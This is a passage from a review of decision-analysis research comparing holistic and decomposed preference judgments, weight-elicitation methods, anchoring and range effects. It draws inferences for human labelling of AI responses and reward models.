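Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, tested the argument directly. Two groups of people evaluated options both holistically and by additive decomposition, then repeated both evaluations. The options had three attributes for one group and five for the other. Ravinder estimated the random error in the holistic ratings, the attribute scores and the weights separately. In both groups, the decomposed scores contained significantly less random error than the holistic ratings, even though the participants had supplied the weights themselves. The errors also fell within the bounds that theorists had calculated.

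The number of attributes made no significant difference to the error in the decomposed scores. This is consistent with the formula. Going from three attributes to five would reduce the standard deviation by only 23% even with fixed, equal weights, and the reduction could be much smaller when the weights are unequal and people have to supply them. A comparison between different groups of people could easily fail to detect a reduction this small.

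Cho's doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech varied the amount of decomposition more widely. Twenty-four students evaluated six hypothetical jobs, whose descriptions covered features such as salary, stress, travel and working hours. Each student judged the jobs at four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on 12 specific attributes. Each took the levels in a different order, so that practice and fatigue would not favour any one level. Two weeks later, the students repeated the exercise.

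The more attributes the students used, the less a job's score changed between the two sessions, although each increase in detail helped less than the one before. However, the correlation between a student's scores in the two sessions did not change significantly. Cho concludes that decomposition makes each option's score more stable but may not make how people rank the options more consistent.

These results can both be true because the average change in a score depends on how widely the scores are spread, and a correlation does not. If two jobs get 80 and 60 points in the first session and 60 and 80 in the second, each score changes by 20 points and the order reverses. Moving all the scores halfway towards 70 gives 75 and 65, then 65 and 75. Each score now changes by only 10 points, but the order still reverses. An average of 12 ratings tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale than a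 single rating, so some of the improvement Cho measured may have come from scores bunching together.

Decomposition might still make the order more consistent. With 24 students and six jobs each, the correlations were imprecise, and the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. The difference between stable scores and a stable order matters to AI developers because more stable scores are of little use for a reward model trained on choices unless the order of the responses becomes more stable too.

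Cho's analysis also suggests when to stop adding attributes. In the best case, going from one attribute to two reduces the standard deviation by 29%, and the next three attributes reduce it by 18%, 13% and about 10%. But a longer list is more likely to include overlapping or irrelevant attributes, and dividing an attribute can change its total weight (the splitting bias). Cho therefore expects the total error to fall at first and later rise. Cho quotes Edwards's rule of thumb that eight attributes are plenty and fifteen are too many. Some of the AI rubrics described earlier are longer than that, but Edwards had human judges in mind, and AI judges may begin to do worse at a quite different number.

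### Do different methods agree better after decomposition?

In the first of Fischer's two experiments, students evaluated hypothetical cars, 12 of them described by three attributes and 18 by nine. They judged whole cars by rating them from 0 to 100, by stating how many dollars more or less each was worth than a standard car, and by choosing probabilities in imaginary gambles. They then used the same three kinds of answer to build decomposed scores. Fischer converted all the results to a 100-point scale and calculated the average difference between methods for each student. The table gives the median of these averages, in points.

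| Methods compared | Decomposed, three attributes | Holistic, three attributes | Decomposed, nine attributes | Holistic, nine attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and dollar values | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Ratings and gambles | 9 | 16 | 6 | 15 |
| Dollar values and gambles | 10 | 22 | 9 | 15 |

The decomposed scores were closer together in every comparison, which Fischer takes as evidence that decomposition reduces random error. But the decomposed methods did not produce more similar rankings of the cars. For cars with three attributes, the median rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97 for the decomposed methods and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the holistic ones. Cho found the same pattern twenty years later using a different standard of reliability.

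The experiment had usable data from only five students. The three decomposed methods also all add up values across attributes, while the students' holistic judgments did not have to follow that rule. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from the shared formula rather than from students expressing their preferences more accurately.

Fischer's second experiment compared decomposed ratings with holistic ones. Ten students judged 27 job offers, one for each combination of three salaries, three cities and three types of work. They rated five of the offers twice, so Fischer could measure how much holistic ratings fluctuate. The two holistic ratings of the same job differed by an average of 6 points out of 100. The decomposed ratings differed from the holistic ones by a median of 7 points, so they predicted a student's holistic rating nearly as well as the student's own earlier rating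 did.

This is good evidence that the two approaches measured much the same thing, but not that decomposition was better. If the decomposed ratings had contained no error, only the holistic ratings would have fluctuated, and the typical difference between the two would have been about 6/√2, or 4 points. The actual difference was 7 points, which suggests that the decomposed ratings had errors of their own or measured something slightly different. The students may also have remembered some of their first ratings, which would make holistic judgment look more reliable than it is.

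Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, also reports that holistic and decomposed methods gave very similar values to jobs with three attributes. Barron describes the study as having 10 participants and 27 jobs, the same numbers as in the second experiment of 1972. The two publications probably describe the same data, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmations. Jobs with three attributes are also an easy test for holistic judgment, since the argument for decomposition is that people struggle with many attributes.

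### Weights inferred from holistic judgments

Fluctuating ratings can still produce reliable weights if there are enough of them. In the regression example, suppose each of the developer's four ratings has an error of 10 points. Each estimated difference in value between the worst and best levels then also has an error of 10 points, which is large compared with the true differences of 40, 24 and 16. With ten independent ratings of each response instead of one, the error falls to about 3 points.

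Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, compared this approach with four others. Seventy participants evaluated imaginary college applicants on four attributes: verbal and mathematical test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. Every participant used all the methods, and the researchers offered money to encourage careful answers. The five approaches were:

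- regression on ten and on fifteen holistic ratings
- direct trade-offs between attributes
- the Analytic Hierarchy Process
- point allocation
- equal weights

The participants also compared 20 pairs of applicants, saying which they preferred and how strongly, and the researchers checked how well each set of weights predicted these answers. The methods gave systematically different weights but on average predicted the comparisons about equally well. Only equal weights did clearly worse. Regression predicted about as well as the methods that asked about attributes directly, even though it had to estimate the five numbers in a simple linear model from as few as ten to fifteen ratings.

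Asking for more detail did not help either. Participants chose one of five curve shapes for the value of each attribute, and models with these curves predicted less accurately than models with straight lines. Choosing a curve is another judgment that people can get wrong, but the linear models may also have described well how people compared the applicants.

This experiment gives little reason to prefer decomposed elicitation of weights, at least with four attributes. It tells us less about whether people should *score* options attribute by attribute, because test scores and grades were already numbers. In AI preference data, someone has to judge how accurate or complete a response is before any weights apply, and errors in those judgments may be larger than errors in the weights.

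### Why holistic judgments are a circular yardstick

Schoemaker and Waid used holistic judgments, the choices between applicants, as their yardstick. Fischer's second experiment also used holistic judgments to assess decomposed ones. Barron recounts that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein objected to this practice in 1977. Research had shown that people are bad at making complex decisions without help, which is the main reason for offering them decomposition. A method that closely reproduces such decisions may also reproduce their faults, so a high correlation could even count against it.

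Testing decomposed judgments by comparing them with holistic ones is circular. If holistic judgments are good enough to be the standard, there is little need to replace them. If they are not, agreement with them does not show that decomposed judgments are any good, and disagreement does not show which of the two is wrong.

When holistic ratings are the benchmark, noise in them also limits how well any method can appear to do. The correlation between two measures can be expected to reach at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If holistic ratings have a test-retest correlation of 0.70, even a perfectly reliable decomposed score can be expected to correlate with them at most √0.70, or about 0.84. Fischer's review found that average correlations between holistic and decomposed judgments in earlier studies usually lay between the low 0.80s and the high 0.90s. In one study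 they were in the low 0.60s, which Fischer suspected was due to noisy holistic answers.

Barron argues that the objection goes too far, because people can give useful holistic judgments when there are fewer than about ten attributes and fewer than fifty options. These judgments are noisy, but a model fitted to them can recover the consistent pattern beneath the noise. Reward models depend on the same assumption. Barron's argument is a reasonable defence of using holistic judgments as data, but it does not make them a neutral standard for deciding whether decomposition is better.

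An outside benchmark avoids the problem. In 1972, Fischer knew of only two experiments that had used one, and in both, decomposed evaluation was slightly better than holistic judgment. Barron describes a way to create a benchmark where none exists. Researchers train people to apply a known set of weights, then elicit the learned weights with different methods and see which method comes closest to the known set. By 1978, Edwards and his colleagues had tried this only in a pilot study. The approach also assumes that the method that works best for weights people have just learned will work best for their own values.

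### Agreement between raters

Organisations that collect ratings often care more about whether different people agree than about whether one person is consistent. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, declined to have reviewers rate proposals on separate attributes, on the grounds that nobody had compared this approach with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) made that comparison by having people at scientific conventions give each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five attributes.

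In four of the six sessions, raters who judged the attributes separately agreed with each other more than those who gave overall ratings, and three of these differences were statistically significant. The advantage was also significant across all six sessions combined. In a second study, with posters, separate ratings again led to more agreement, but the difference was not significant.

This is a point in favour of decomposition, but agreement between people can increase even when error does not fall. Suppose two labellers both score a response 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for safety. One puts 70% of the weight on accuracy and the other puts 70% on safety, so their overall ratings are 0.65 and 0.45. If the developer collects only the attribute scores and weights them equally, both labellers' totals are 0.55. The labellers still disagree about how much safety matters, but the data don't record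 that disagreement, which a developer would need in order to learn how people trade one attribute off against another.

### Why people prefer overall ratings

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) again looked at individual raters in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*. In two experiments, participants rated colleges that differed on four attributes, both overall and attribute by attribute. The researchers combined the attribute ratings with and without the participants' own importance points. Both kinds of combined score were more closely related to the colleges' attributes than the overall ratings were. This result was almost inevitable, because a sum of four attribute ratings can hardly depend on anything else.

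In their other, harder test, participants compared colleges in pairs, and the researchers checked which ratings better matched the resulting order. The combined attribute ratings matched it better, even though the paired comparisons were also holistic and might have been expected to favour the overall ratings. This is some of the best evidence for decomposition, because it also concerns the order of the options.

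In the second experiment, however, this advantage appeared when participants judged 10 colleges but not when they judged 60. This may be because people develop a steadier sense of the overall scale as they see more options, or because rating 60 colleges on four attributes takes 240 judgments and tired participants became careless. AI labellers often judge far more than 60 responses, so an advantage found in a small trial may not last through a large project. Annotation experiments on AI responses could test whether it does.

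In all three experiments, participants preferred to give overall ratings, even though these did worse statistically. They may have preferred them partly because they are easier. Schoemaker and Waid's participants also tended to trust methods less when they found them harder. Arkes and colleagues tested another explanation, which they call "gamesmanship", that people prefer overall ratings because these make it easier to reward an appealing quality that should not count. For example, a recruiter charmed by an applicant from the same home town can raise an overall rating a little without writing down why, but has no obvious place to reward the shared home town on a form that asks only about skills and experience.

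Their third experiment, with job applicants, gave this idea some support, because the separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information. In AI preference data, flattery could have the same role as the home town. A labeller who enjoys a compliment can reward it in an overall judgment without having to say that compliments deserve points.

The same freedom lets people consider things that should count but are missing from the list. Fischer warns that laboratory studies overstate the agreement between the two approaches, because the experimenter gives participants all the attributes in advance, so both kinds of judgment use the same information. Outside the laboratory, a holistic judgment may differ from a decomposed score because the person noticed something nobody had thought to list. If one response to the bleach question told the user to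 shut the bathroom door and window while working, a labeller could give it a lower overall rating, but a safety score that only counts warnings would not change.

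## Why do different methods give the same person different weights?

A person who answers one kind of question consistently may still give quite different weights when the question changes. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States by four methods. These were swing weighting, the trade-off method, a ratio method much like SMART, and pricing out, in which people say how much money an improvement on each attribute would be worth.

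The researchers applied three standards. The first, internal consistency, was whether a person's ranking of the attributes agreed with the numbers they gave by the same method. Someone who ranks safety above cost but gives cost more points fails this test, and the trade-off method did worst on it. The second, convergence, was whether different methods produced similar weights. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, while the ratio and swing weights correlated best. The third, external validity, was whether the weights agreed with those of managers at the US Department of Energy. Pricing out did best on this standard, and the ratio and swing methods had problems.

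The first two standards therefore favour the ratio and swing methods, and the third favours pricing out. Borcherding and colleagues recommended pricing out, and the trade-off method with an analyst to help people correct their inconsistencies. This advice relies on the managers' weights as a standard. The participants may have had different priorities from the managers, but that can't explain why one method brought the same people's weights closer to the managers' than another did.

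Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, report that pricing out gave price ten times the importance that the other three methods did. If the managers also stated their trade-offs in money, their weights could contain the same exaggeration. Pricing out's closer match to those weights would then be little evidence that it is more accurate.

### Five methods for comparing jobs

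Few people have settled views on nuclear waste sites, so some of the disagreement might come from the problem being unfamiliar. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment, the 407 participants, most of them students, instead compared jobs or careers relevant to them. Each participant named three, picked two to five attributes and rated the jobs on each. They then weighted the attributes using five methods in random order: direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and one of four versions of AHP.

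All five methods put the same job first for 281 participants (69%) and gave the same full ranking for 227 (56%). Any two methods agreed on the best job for between 75% and 89% of participants. SMARTER weights, which the researchers calculated from the rankings alone, agreed with the four methods other than AHP for 76% to 78% of participants.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the test was easy. It used only three jobs, and if one of them is best on every attribute, no set of weights can change the result. Participants had also ranked the attributes before weighting them, and the researchers used this ranking to word the later questions, which left the methods less room to disagree. Even so, nearly a third of the participants would have got a different best job from at least one method. Their own reactions would have been little help in deciding which method to trust,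 because they thought all the methods' scores reflected their opinions about equally well.

The weights themselves differed more. The table shows the average ratio of the most important attribute's weight to the second most important attribute's weight. Each row is a separate group of 92 to 112 people. The groups used different versions of AHP but the same four other methods.

| Version of AHP the group used | AHP | Direct rating | SMART | Swing weighting | Trade-off method |
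|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-to-9 scale, ranges not shown | 3.76 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| 1-to-9 scale, ranges shown | 3.93 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| Balanced scale, ranges not shown | 2.17 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Balanced scale, ranges shown | 2.44 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.56 |

Direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method gave similar weight ratios, while SMART and especially AHP gave higher ones. With only two attributes, a ratio of 3.93 means weights of 0.80 and 0.20, while 1.31 means 0.57 and 0.43. The balanced scale, which uses smaller numbers, removed most of AHP's excess.

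The high ratios on the 1-to-9 scale are probably exaggerated. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite an experiment in which Schoner and Wedley used objects whose real weights were known and found AHP less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART. They also found, in an earlier experiment, that the balanced scale made AHP more accurate.

In both AHP and the trade-off method, participants compared every pair of attributes, so the researchers could check their answers for contradictions. On an index from 0 (no contradictions) to 1, the average for the trade-off method rose from 0.15 with three attributes to 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. For AHP on the 1-to-9 scale without ranges, it rose from 0.17 to 0.28 and 0.39. The balanced scale generally led to fewer contradictions, but contradictions still increased with the number of attributes.

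All 36 people whose trade-off answers were perfectly consistent had said that every attribute was equally important, so their consistency was not a sign of careful thought. Another 35 of the 373 people gave at least one answer that implied a weight of zero, for example that a job with the best salary and the worst career prospects was no better than a job with the worst of both.

### Ranks in round numbers

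Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may use numbers mainly to express a ranking, and choose them from a small set that comes easily to mind. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, compared with 44% in SMART and 35% in direct rating. Another 33% in direct rating used only whole numbers from 1 to 10.

On this account, the starting number largely determines how far apart the weights are. Suppose the developer in the bleach example is sure only that accuracy comes first, completeness second and safety third, and moves to the next multiple of ten each time. SMART starts with 10 points for safety, so the developer gives completeness 20 and accuracy 30. Swing weighting starts with 100 for accuracy, so the developer gives completeness 90 and safety 80.

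| Points for accuracy, completeness and safety | Weights | Value of response A | Value of response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART: 30, 20, 10 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Swing weighting: 100, 90, 80 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The developer ranks the attributes in the same order both times, but A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second. The two sets are perfectly correlated, because the weights in each set fall in equal steps. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen warn against relying on correlations for this reason. Borcherding and colleagues measured agreement between methods by correlation, so their ratio and swing weights could have correlated well and still led to different choices.

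Real participants took bigger steps than this imaginary developer, but their weights were also more spread out in SMART than in swing weighting. Among people who weighted three attributes, the largest weight was on average 5.45 times the smallest in SMART and 2.75 times in swing weighting.

The same habit could explain why weights were more spread out when people had more attributes. Someone who gives two attributes 100 and 80 points may give a third 50, which raises the ratio of largest to smallest from 1.25 to 2 but leaves the ratio between the top two unchanged. The data fit this pattern. In SMART, for example, the average ratio of largest to smallest rose from 2.79 with two attributes to 6.19 with five, but for every method the ratio between the top two did not depend on the number of attributes. However, people who listed five attributes had probably included a minor one that deserved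 a low weight, which could also explain the wider spread. Because participants decided for themselves how many attributes to list, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Participants also rarely went outside the range from 10 to 100. Only 4% gave any attribute more than 100 points in SMART, and only 2% gave any fewer than 10 in swing weighting. The largest possible ratio between two weights was therefore about 10 for almost everyone, close to AHP's limit of 9. The researchers were unsure whether this was a habit or whether people had left out attributes that hardly mattered to them.

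The AHP answers provide a more direct test, because the two scales attach different numbers to the same words. "Slightly more important" stands for 3 on the 1-to-9 scale and 1.5 on the balanced scale, yet people chose that label or a stronger one in 86% of answers on the first scale and 88% on the second. As a result, the share of answers that implied a ratio of at least 3 was 86% on the 1-to-9 scale but 45% on the balanced one. If people had real ratios in mind, those using the balanced scale would have needed stronger words to express them.

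Answers above "strongly more important" made up 30% of the total on the 1-to-9 scale and 45% on the balanced scale, so some participants seem to have adjusted their words to the numbers, though not nearly enough. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen therefore go a little too far when they conclude that participants used the scales without considering what the numbers meant.

They advise analysts to use more than one method and watch for these effects, rather than look for a single best method. Using several methods is a sensible check, but averaging them would not recover a person's true ratios if the person had only a ranking in mind.

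Even two very similar response formats can produce different weights. *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000) compared direct rating with point allocation by asking people for weights twice. The two methods gave very different patterns of weights from the most to the least important attribute. Direct rating was more reliable. When the researchers applied both sets of each person's weights to simulated options, the same option came first 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% of the time with point allocation. Participants also preferred direct rating.

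One plausible reason is that point allocation has a fixed total, so a person who changes the points for one attribute must also change the points for at least one other, whereas in direct rating they can leave the other ratings alone. But a person who habitually picks the same round numbers would also look reliable when retested, whether or not those numbers reflect the value of the attributes.

### Starting points

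Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they encounter. SMART's 10 points and swing weighting's 100 could both act as anchors. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) tested both methods on university students who were choosing a means of transport. SMART gave the most important attributes higher weights than swing weighting did, and the least important ones lower weights. This matches the difference in spread from 1997.

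Rezaei and colleagues argue that both methods still make the weights too similar. They favour the best-worst method, in which a person compares the best attribute with all the others and all the others with the worst. Using these two opposite anchors may cause their biases to offset each other. The students' weights were more spread out with this method, but nobody knew their true weights, and the AHP results show that weights can also be too spread out. Rezaei invented the best-worst method, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

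A cleaner way to study anchoring is to keep the method the same and change only the starting point. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) did this for value functions, which convert an attribute's levels into values. The 320 participants, from six European countries, imagined choosing a flat with a monthly rent of €700 to €1,500 and a commute of 5 to 20 kilometres. They had to find the rent whose value was halfway between the values of the worst and best rents.

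Before giving their own midpoint, one group considered two low values, €860 and €1,020, and another considered two high values, €1,340 and €1,180. The first group's midpoint was on average 42% of the way up the range and the second group's was 49%, or about €1,036 and €1,092 on the full range. For the commute, the average midpoints were 40% after low starting points and 45% after high ones.

The starting points also affected the overall scores. Sun and colleagues adjusted the ranges so that each attribute had a weight of 0.5, then asked each participant to describe a third flat that was as good as two others, each worth exactly 0.5. The third flat's calculated value should have been 0.5 in every group, but it was lowest after low starting points and highest after high ones.

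For rent, it helped to suggest either no midpoint or one low and one high, since both approaches produced midpoints between those of the two anchored groups. The results for the commute were less clear. Suggesting one low and one high midpoint led to answers of 39% and 40%, no higher than after two low suggestions, and the overall difference among the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

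The trade-off method calculates weights from value functions, so an anchored midpoint would affect the weights too, although this experiment did not measure them. Suppose the developer in the bleach example is still indifferent at 84% and 76% accuracy, and value rises in a straight line on either side of the midpoint. Moving the midpoint from 49% to 42% of the accuracy range would then lower the weight of accuracy from about 0.50 to 0.47. This drop is much smaller than the gap between AHP and the other methods.

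### Choosing and matching

Most preference data for AI consist of choices, which involve no points and no starting number. But people also trade attributes off differently when they choose than when they adjust one option to match another, as in the trade-off method. The classic evidence comes from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one of their problems, about 600 people a year die in traffic accidents in Israel, and the government is considering two programmes:

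| Programme | Expected casualties a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the programmes, 67% chose X. Other people saw the same problem with one of the costs missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally good. These answers also reveal a preference, because someone who says that X would be as good as Y at $40 million must think X is worse than Y at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X.

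Programme X costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per casualty prevented. Most of the people who chose acted as if preventing a casualty was worth more than that, and nearly all of those who matched acted as if it was worth less. Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect: people give the more important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. They argue that "it saves more lives" is a good enough reason for a choice, whereas people who match have to work out how many dollars a given number of lives is worth.

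The gap does not show which answer is distorted, and matching has a known bias of its own. Delquié's *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993) examined how the form of the response contributes to such inconsistencies. People give an attribute more weight when they answer in its units, an effect called scale compatibility. People who fill in a missing cost may therefore give money too much weight, which would favour the cheaper programme. This could explain some of the difference between 67% and 4%.

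Anchoring is a likely cause of scale compatibility. In a practice question from Huber and colleagues, one ski trip costs $300 and has a 50% chance of good snow. Participants had to name the price at which a trip with a 90% chance would be equally good, and the correct answer was $570. A person who starts from $300 and stops too early, at $450, has valued the better snow at $150 instead of $270. That answer gives money too much weight relative to snow.

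The direction of the error depends on where the person starts. When our developer lowers accuracy from 100% until two responses are equally good, the correct answer is 84%. If the developer stops too early, at 88%, completeness appears to be worth 0.7 times as much as accuracy instead of 0.6. If the developer instead raises accuracy from the other response's 60% and stops at 80%, completeness appears to be worth only 0.5 times as much. An analyst could ask the question both ways and compare the answers. Delquié's *Bi-Matching* (1997) proposes another remedy, in which people adjust two attributes together instead of one.

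Choices also depend on what people compare the options with. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more social contact. When participants imagined leaving a job with a very short commute and little social contact, 70% chose the shorter commute. When they imagined leaving a sociable job with a long commute, 33% did. People tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so an attribute counted for more when both new jobs were worse on it than the old one.

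### Expressing values that somebody else has set

Huber and colleagues gave participants the weights, which removed much of the uncertainty about which answer is right. MBA students imagined working for a company that sells ski holidays. Bars that stayed on the screen throughout showed how much the company valued each level of five attributes, such as price, slope quality and the chance of good snow. Participants rated single trips, chose among three trips, and adjusted one trip until it was as good as another. They earned more money if their answers matched the company's values.

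In the first experiment, 80 participants saw attributes whose value rose in equal steps. In the second, 60 participants saw some attributes whose value rose faster at the bottom of the range and others whose value rose faster at the top. The table compares the weights implied by their answers with the correct ones.

| Difference from the correct figure | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
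| Weight of the most important attribute, first experiment | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Weight of the most important attribute, second experiment | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Share of an attribute's value in the lower half of its levels, first experiment | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Share of an attribute's value in the lower half of its levels, second experiment | +30% | +21% | −5% |

Participants always gave their matching answers in the units of the most important attribute, and this attribute got far too much weight. In the first experiment, an error of 46% would turn the attribute's correct weight of 0.36 into about 0.53. Apart from this overweighting, matching was the most accurate of the three tasks.

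The experiments found no prominence effect in choice, and the small reductions in the top attribute's weight were not statistically significant. But in both choice and rating, participants weighted the three most important attributes too similarly. When two correct weights differed by 10 percentage points, participants' weights differed by only about 7 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second.

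When making choices, participants erred in a different way, by giving too much weight to the difference between an attribute's worst and middle levels. In the first experiment, this difference should have made up 50% of each attribute's value, but in their choices it made up about 70%. This was an error and not a matter of taste, since the company's values were on the screen. People may rule out any option with a very bad feature before considering its merits, or they may treat anything below the middle level as a loss.

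Participants' confidence was not a good guide either. In the first experiment, they felt most confident about their choices and least confident about matching, although matching reproduced most of the company's values better.

Huber and colleagues suggest three reasons why prominence disappeared. Participants considered five attributes, while earlier studies usually had two; they were applying someone else's values; and the bars may have encouraged them to go through the attributes one by one. The experiments did not test these reasons separately, so it is unclear whether prominence would return if participants had the same five attributes but no bars.

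### What might choices between AI responses contain?

What follows is inference, because the people in these experiments judged jobs, flats, ski trips and public programmes. None of the experiments included AI responses or used an AI model as a judge.

Labellers who choose between two responses don't give any numbers, so their choices avoid the problems with round numbers and starting points. Prominence could still affect these choices, most likely when labellers use their own judgment and the responses differ in only one or two obvious ways. Suppose one answer to the bleach question is slightly more accurate and the other covers several more steps. A labeller who considers accuracy most important can easily justify choosing the first, even if the same labeller, asked for an exchange rate, would have given up that much accuracy for the extra steps. A reward model trained on many such choices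 would sacrifice more completeness for accuracy than the labellers would on reflection.

The road safety problem suggests how large the effect could be. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 67% preference for programme X means its reward is 0.7 units higher than Y's. If a developer instead used the preferences implied by matching, X's reward would be 3.2 units lower than Y's. This is an extreme case, and matching may have exaggerated the importance of money, but no single pair of rewards could represent both sets of answers.

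Labellers who apply a long set of written guidelines are more like the participants in the ski experiments, so one would expect nearly the opposite result, with the main attributes getting weights that are too similar. But guidelines rarely include anything as exact as the company's bars, and an instruction to put one quality first, like those OpenAI gave its labellers, might itself make that quality prominent.

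The ski experiments also suggest that labellers' choices would give too much weight to bad features. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, raising it from 60% to 80% should add 0.25 to a response's value, and so should raising it from 80% to 100%. If labellers distorted their choices as much as the participants in the first ski experiment did, the first increase would add about 0.35 and the second about 0.15. A reward model trained on these choices would then favour avoiding a poor answer much more than turning a decent one into an excellent one. Some developers may want that for safety, but the response format would produce it whether or not they had chosen it.

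A developer who collects only labellers' choices would have trouble noticing this distortion. If the labellers all put too much weight on the same attribute, their choices can be consistent and a reward model can predict them well. To detect the distortion, the developer would need some of the same labellers to answer a different kind of question about the same attributes, such as how many useful steps would make up for one more factual error.

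## What should happen to weights when the range of options changes?

Suppose the developer in the bleach example discards every response in which fewer than 80% of the statements are correct. The accuracy range now runs from 80% to 100%, half as wide as before. The weight on accuracy should therefore fall, even though the developer cares about accuracy as much as before.

### The range rule

When value rises in a straight line, each unit of an attribute adds the weight divided by the range to a response's score. One percentage point of accuracy adds 0.5/40 = 0.0125, and one useful step adds 0.3/8 = 0.0375, so a step is worth 3 points of accuracy. The developer's values have not changed, so a step must still be worth 3 points after the range shrinks. If Rᵢ is the old range of attribute i and rᵢ is the new one, the new weights wᵢ′ must satisfy

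wᵢ′/rᵢ = c × wᵢ/Rᵢ

with the same constant c for every attribute. Choosing c so that the new weights sum to 1 gives

wᵢ′ = wᵢ(rᵢ/Rᵢ) / Σ wⱼ(rⱼ/Rⱼ)

Before the weights are divided by their sum, each is proportional to its attribute's range. Halving the accuracy range therefore cuts the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25, while completeness stays at 0.3 and the third attribute at 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives new weights of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so completeness now has the largest weight.

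*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) derives the same rule for values that don't follow a straight line. The analyst multiplies the old weight by the share of the attribute's old value that the new range still covers. If going from 60% to 80% accuracy had provided 70% of the value, 30% would remain, and the weights would become 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31.

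Keeping the old weights can reverse a choice. Let response C be a new candidate that is less accurate than response A but covers more steps and gives more warnings:

| | Accuracy | Steps | Warnings | Old range, old weights | New range, new weights | New range, old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 100% | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Response C | 90% | 8 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.675 |

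C is better by the developer's values, and the range rule preserves that result. If the old weights are kept for the new range, A scores higher. A 10-point lead in accuracy used to cover a quarter of the range and now covers half of it, so it counts for twice as much, and one extra warning is now worth 4 percentage points of accuracy instead of 8.

### How far do people adjust?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight attributes with SMART, then changed the range of one attribute and asked again. The students evaluated flats, for which the range of break-ins per year changed, and sites for a gas plant, for which the range of environmental damage changed. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave usable answers, producing 40 new sets of weights. The weight moved in the right direction in 19 sets, about as many as expected from guessing, and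 only one set was correct.

This was a hard test, because the correct change was usually less than 20% and ordinary fluctuation in the answers could have hidden it. The second experiment was much simpler. It had two attributes, a car's fuel economy and its weight in pounds, and the experimenter supplied importance weights of 0.667 and 0.333. Then every car's fuel economy doubled, which changed the range from 10–30 to 20–60 miles per gallon. The ratio of the importance weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1, but 24 of 34 students said that the weights should stay the same, and five gave the correct answer.

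A second group, whose instructions said the weights should change, did worse, and most of its usable answers went in the wrong direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect the wording confused people. Fuel economy was also a poor choice, because going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves twice as much fuel per mile as going from 20 to 60. A student thinking of fuel bills therefore had a good reason to lower the weight. The experimenter's stated values ruled out this reasoning, but a student could easily have missed that.

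Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) later measured how far people adjust their weights when the ranges change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, they compared asking people directly for the ratios between weights with estimating the weights by regression. People adjusted too little with both methods, but the regression weights came closer to the rule. This makes sense if people can trade attributes off reasonably well when making a judgment but have more trouble expressing those trade-offs as ratios of importance.

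Their range sensitivity index measures how far a weight's odds, w/(1 − w), move. It is 0 if the weight doesn't move and 1 if it moves exactly as far as it should. In the bleach example, the odds for accuracy should fall from 0.5/0.5 = 1 to 0.33/0.67 = 0.5. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Monat also describes the typical adjustment in those experiments as half of what it should have been, so the mean is only a rough guide. With an index of 0.34, our developer would lower the weight of accuracy from 0.50 to 0.45 instead of 0.33.

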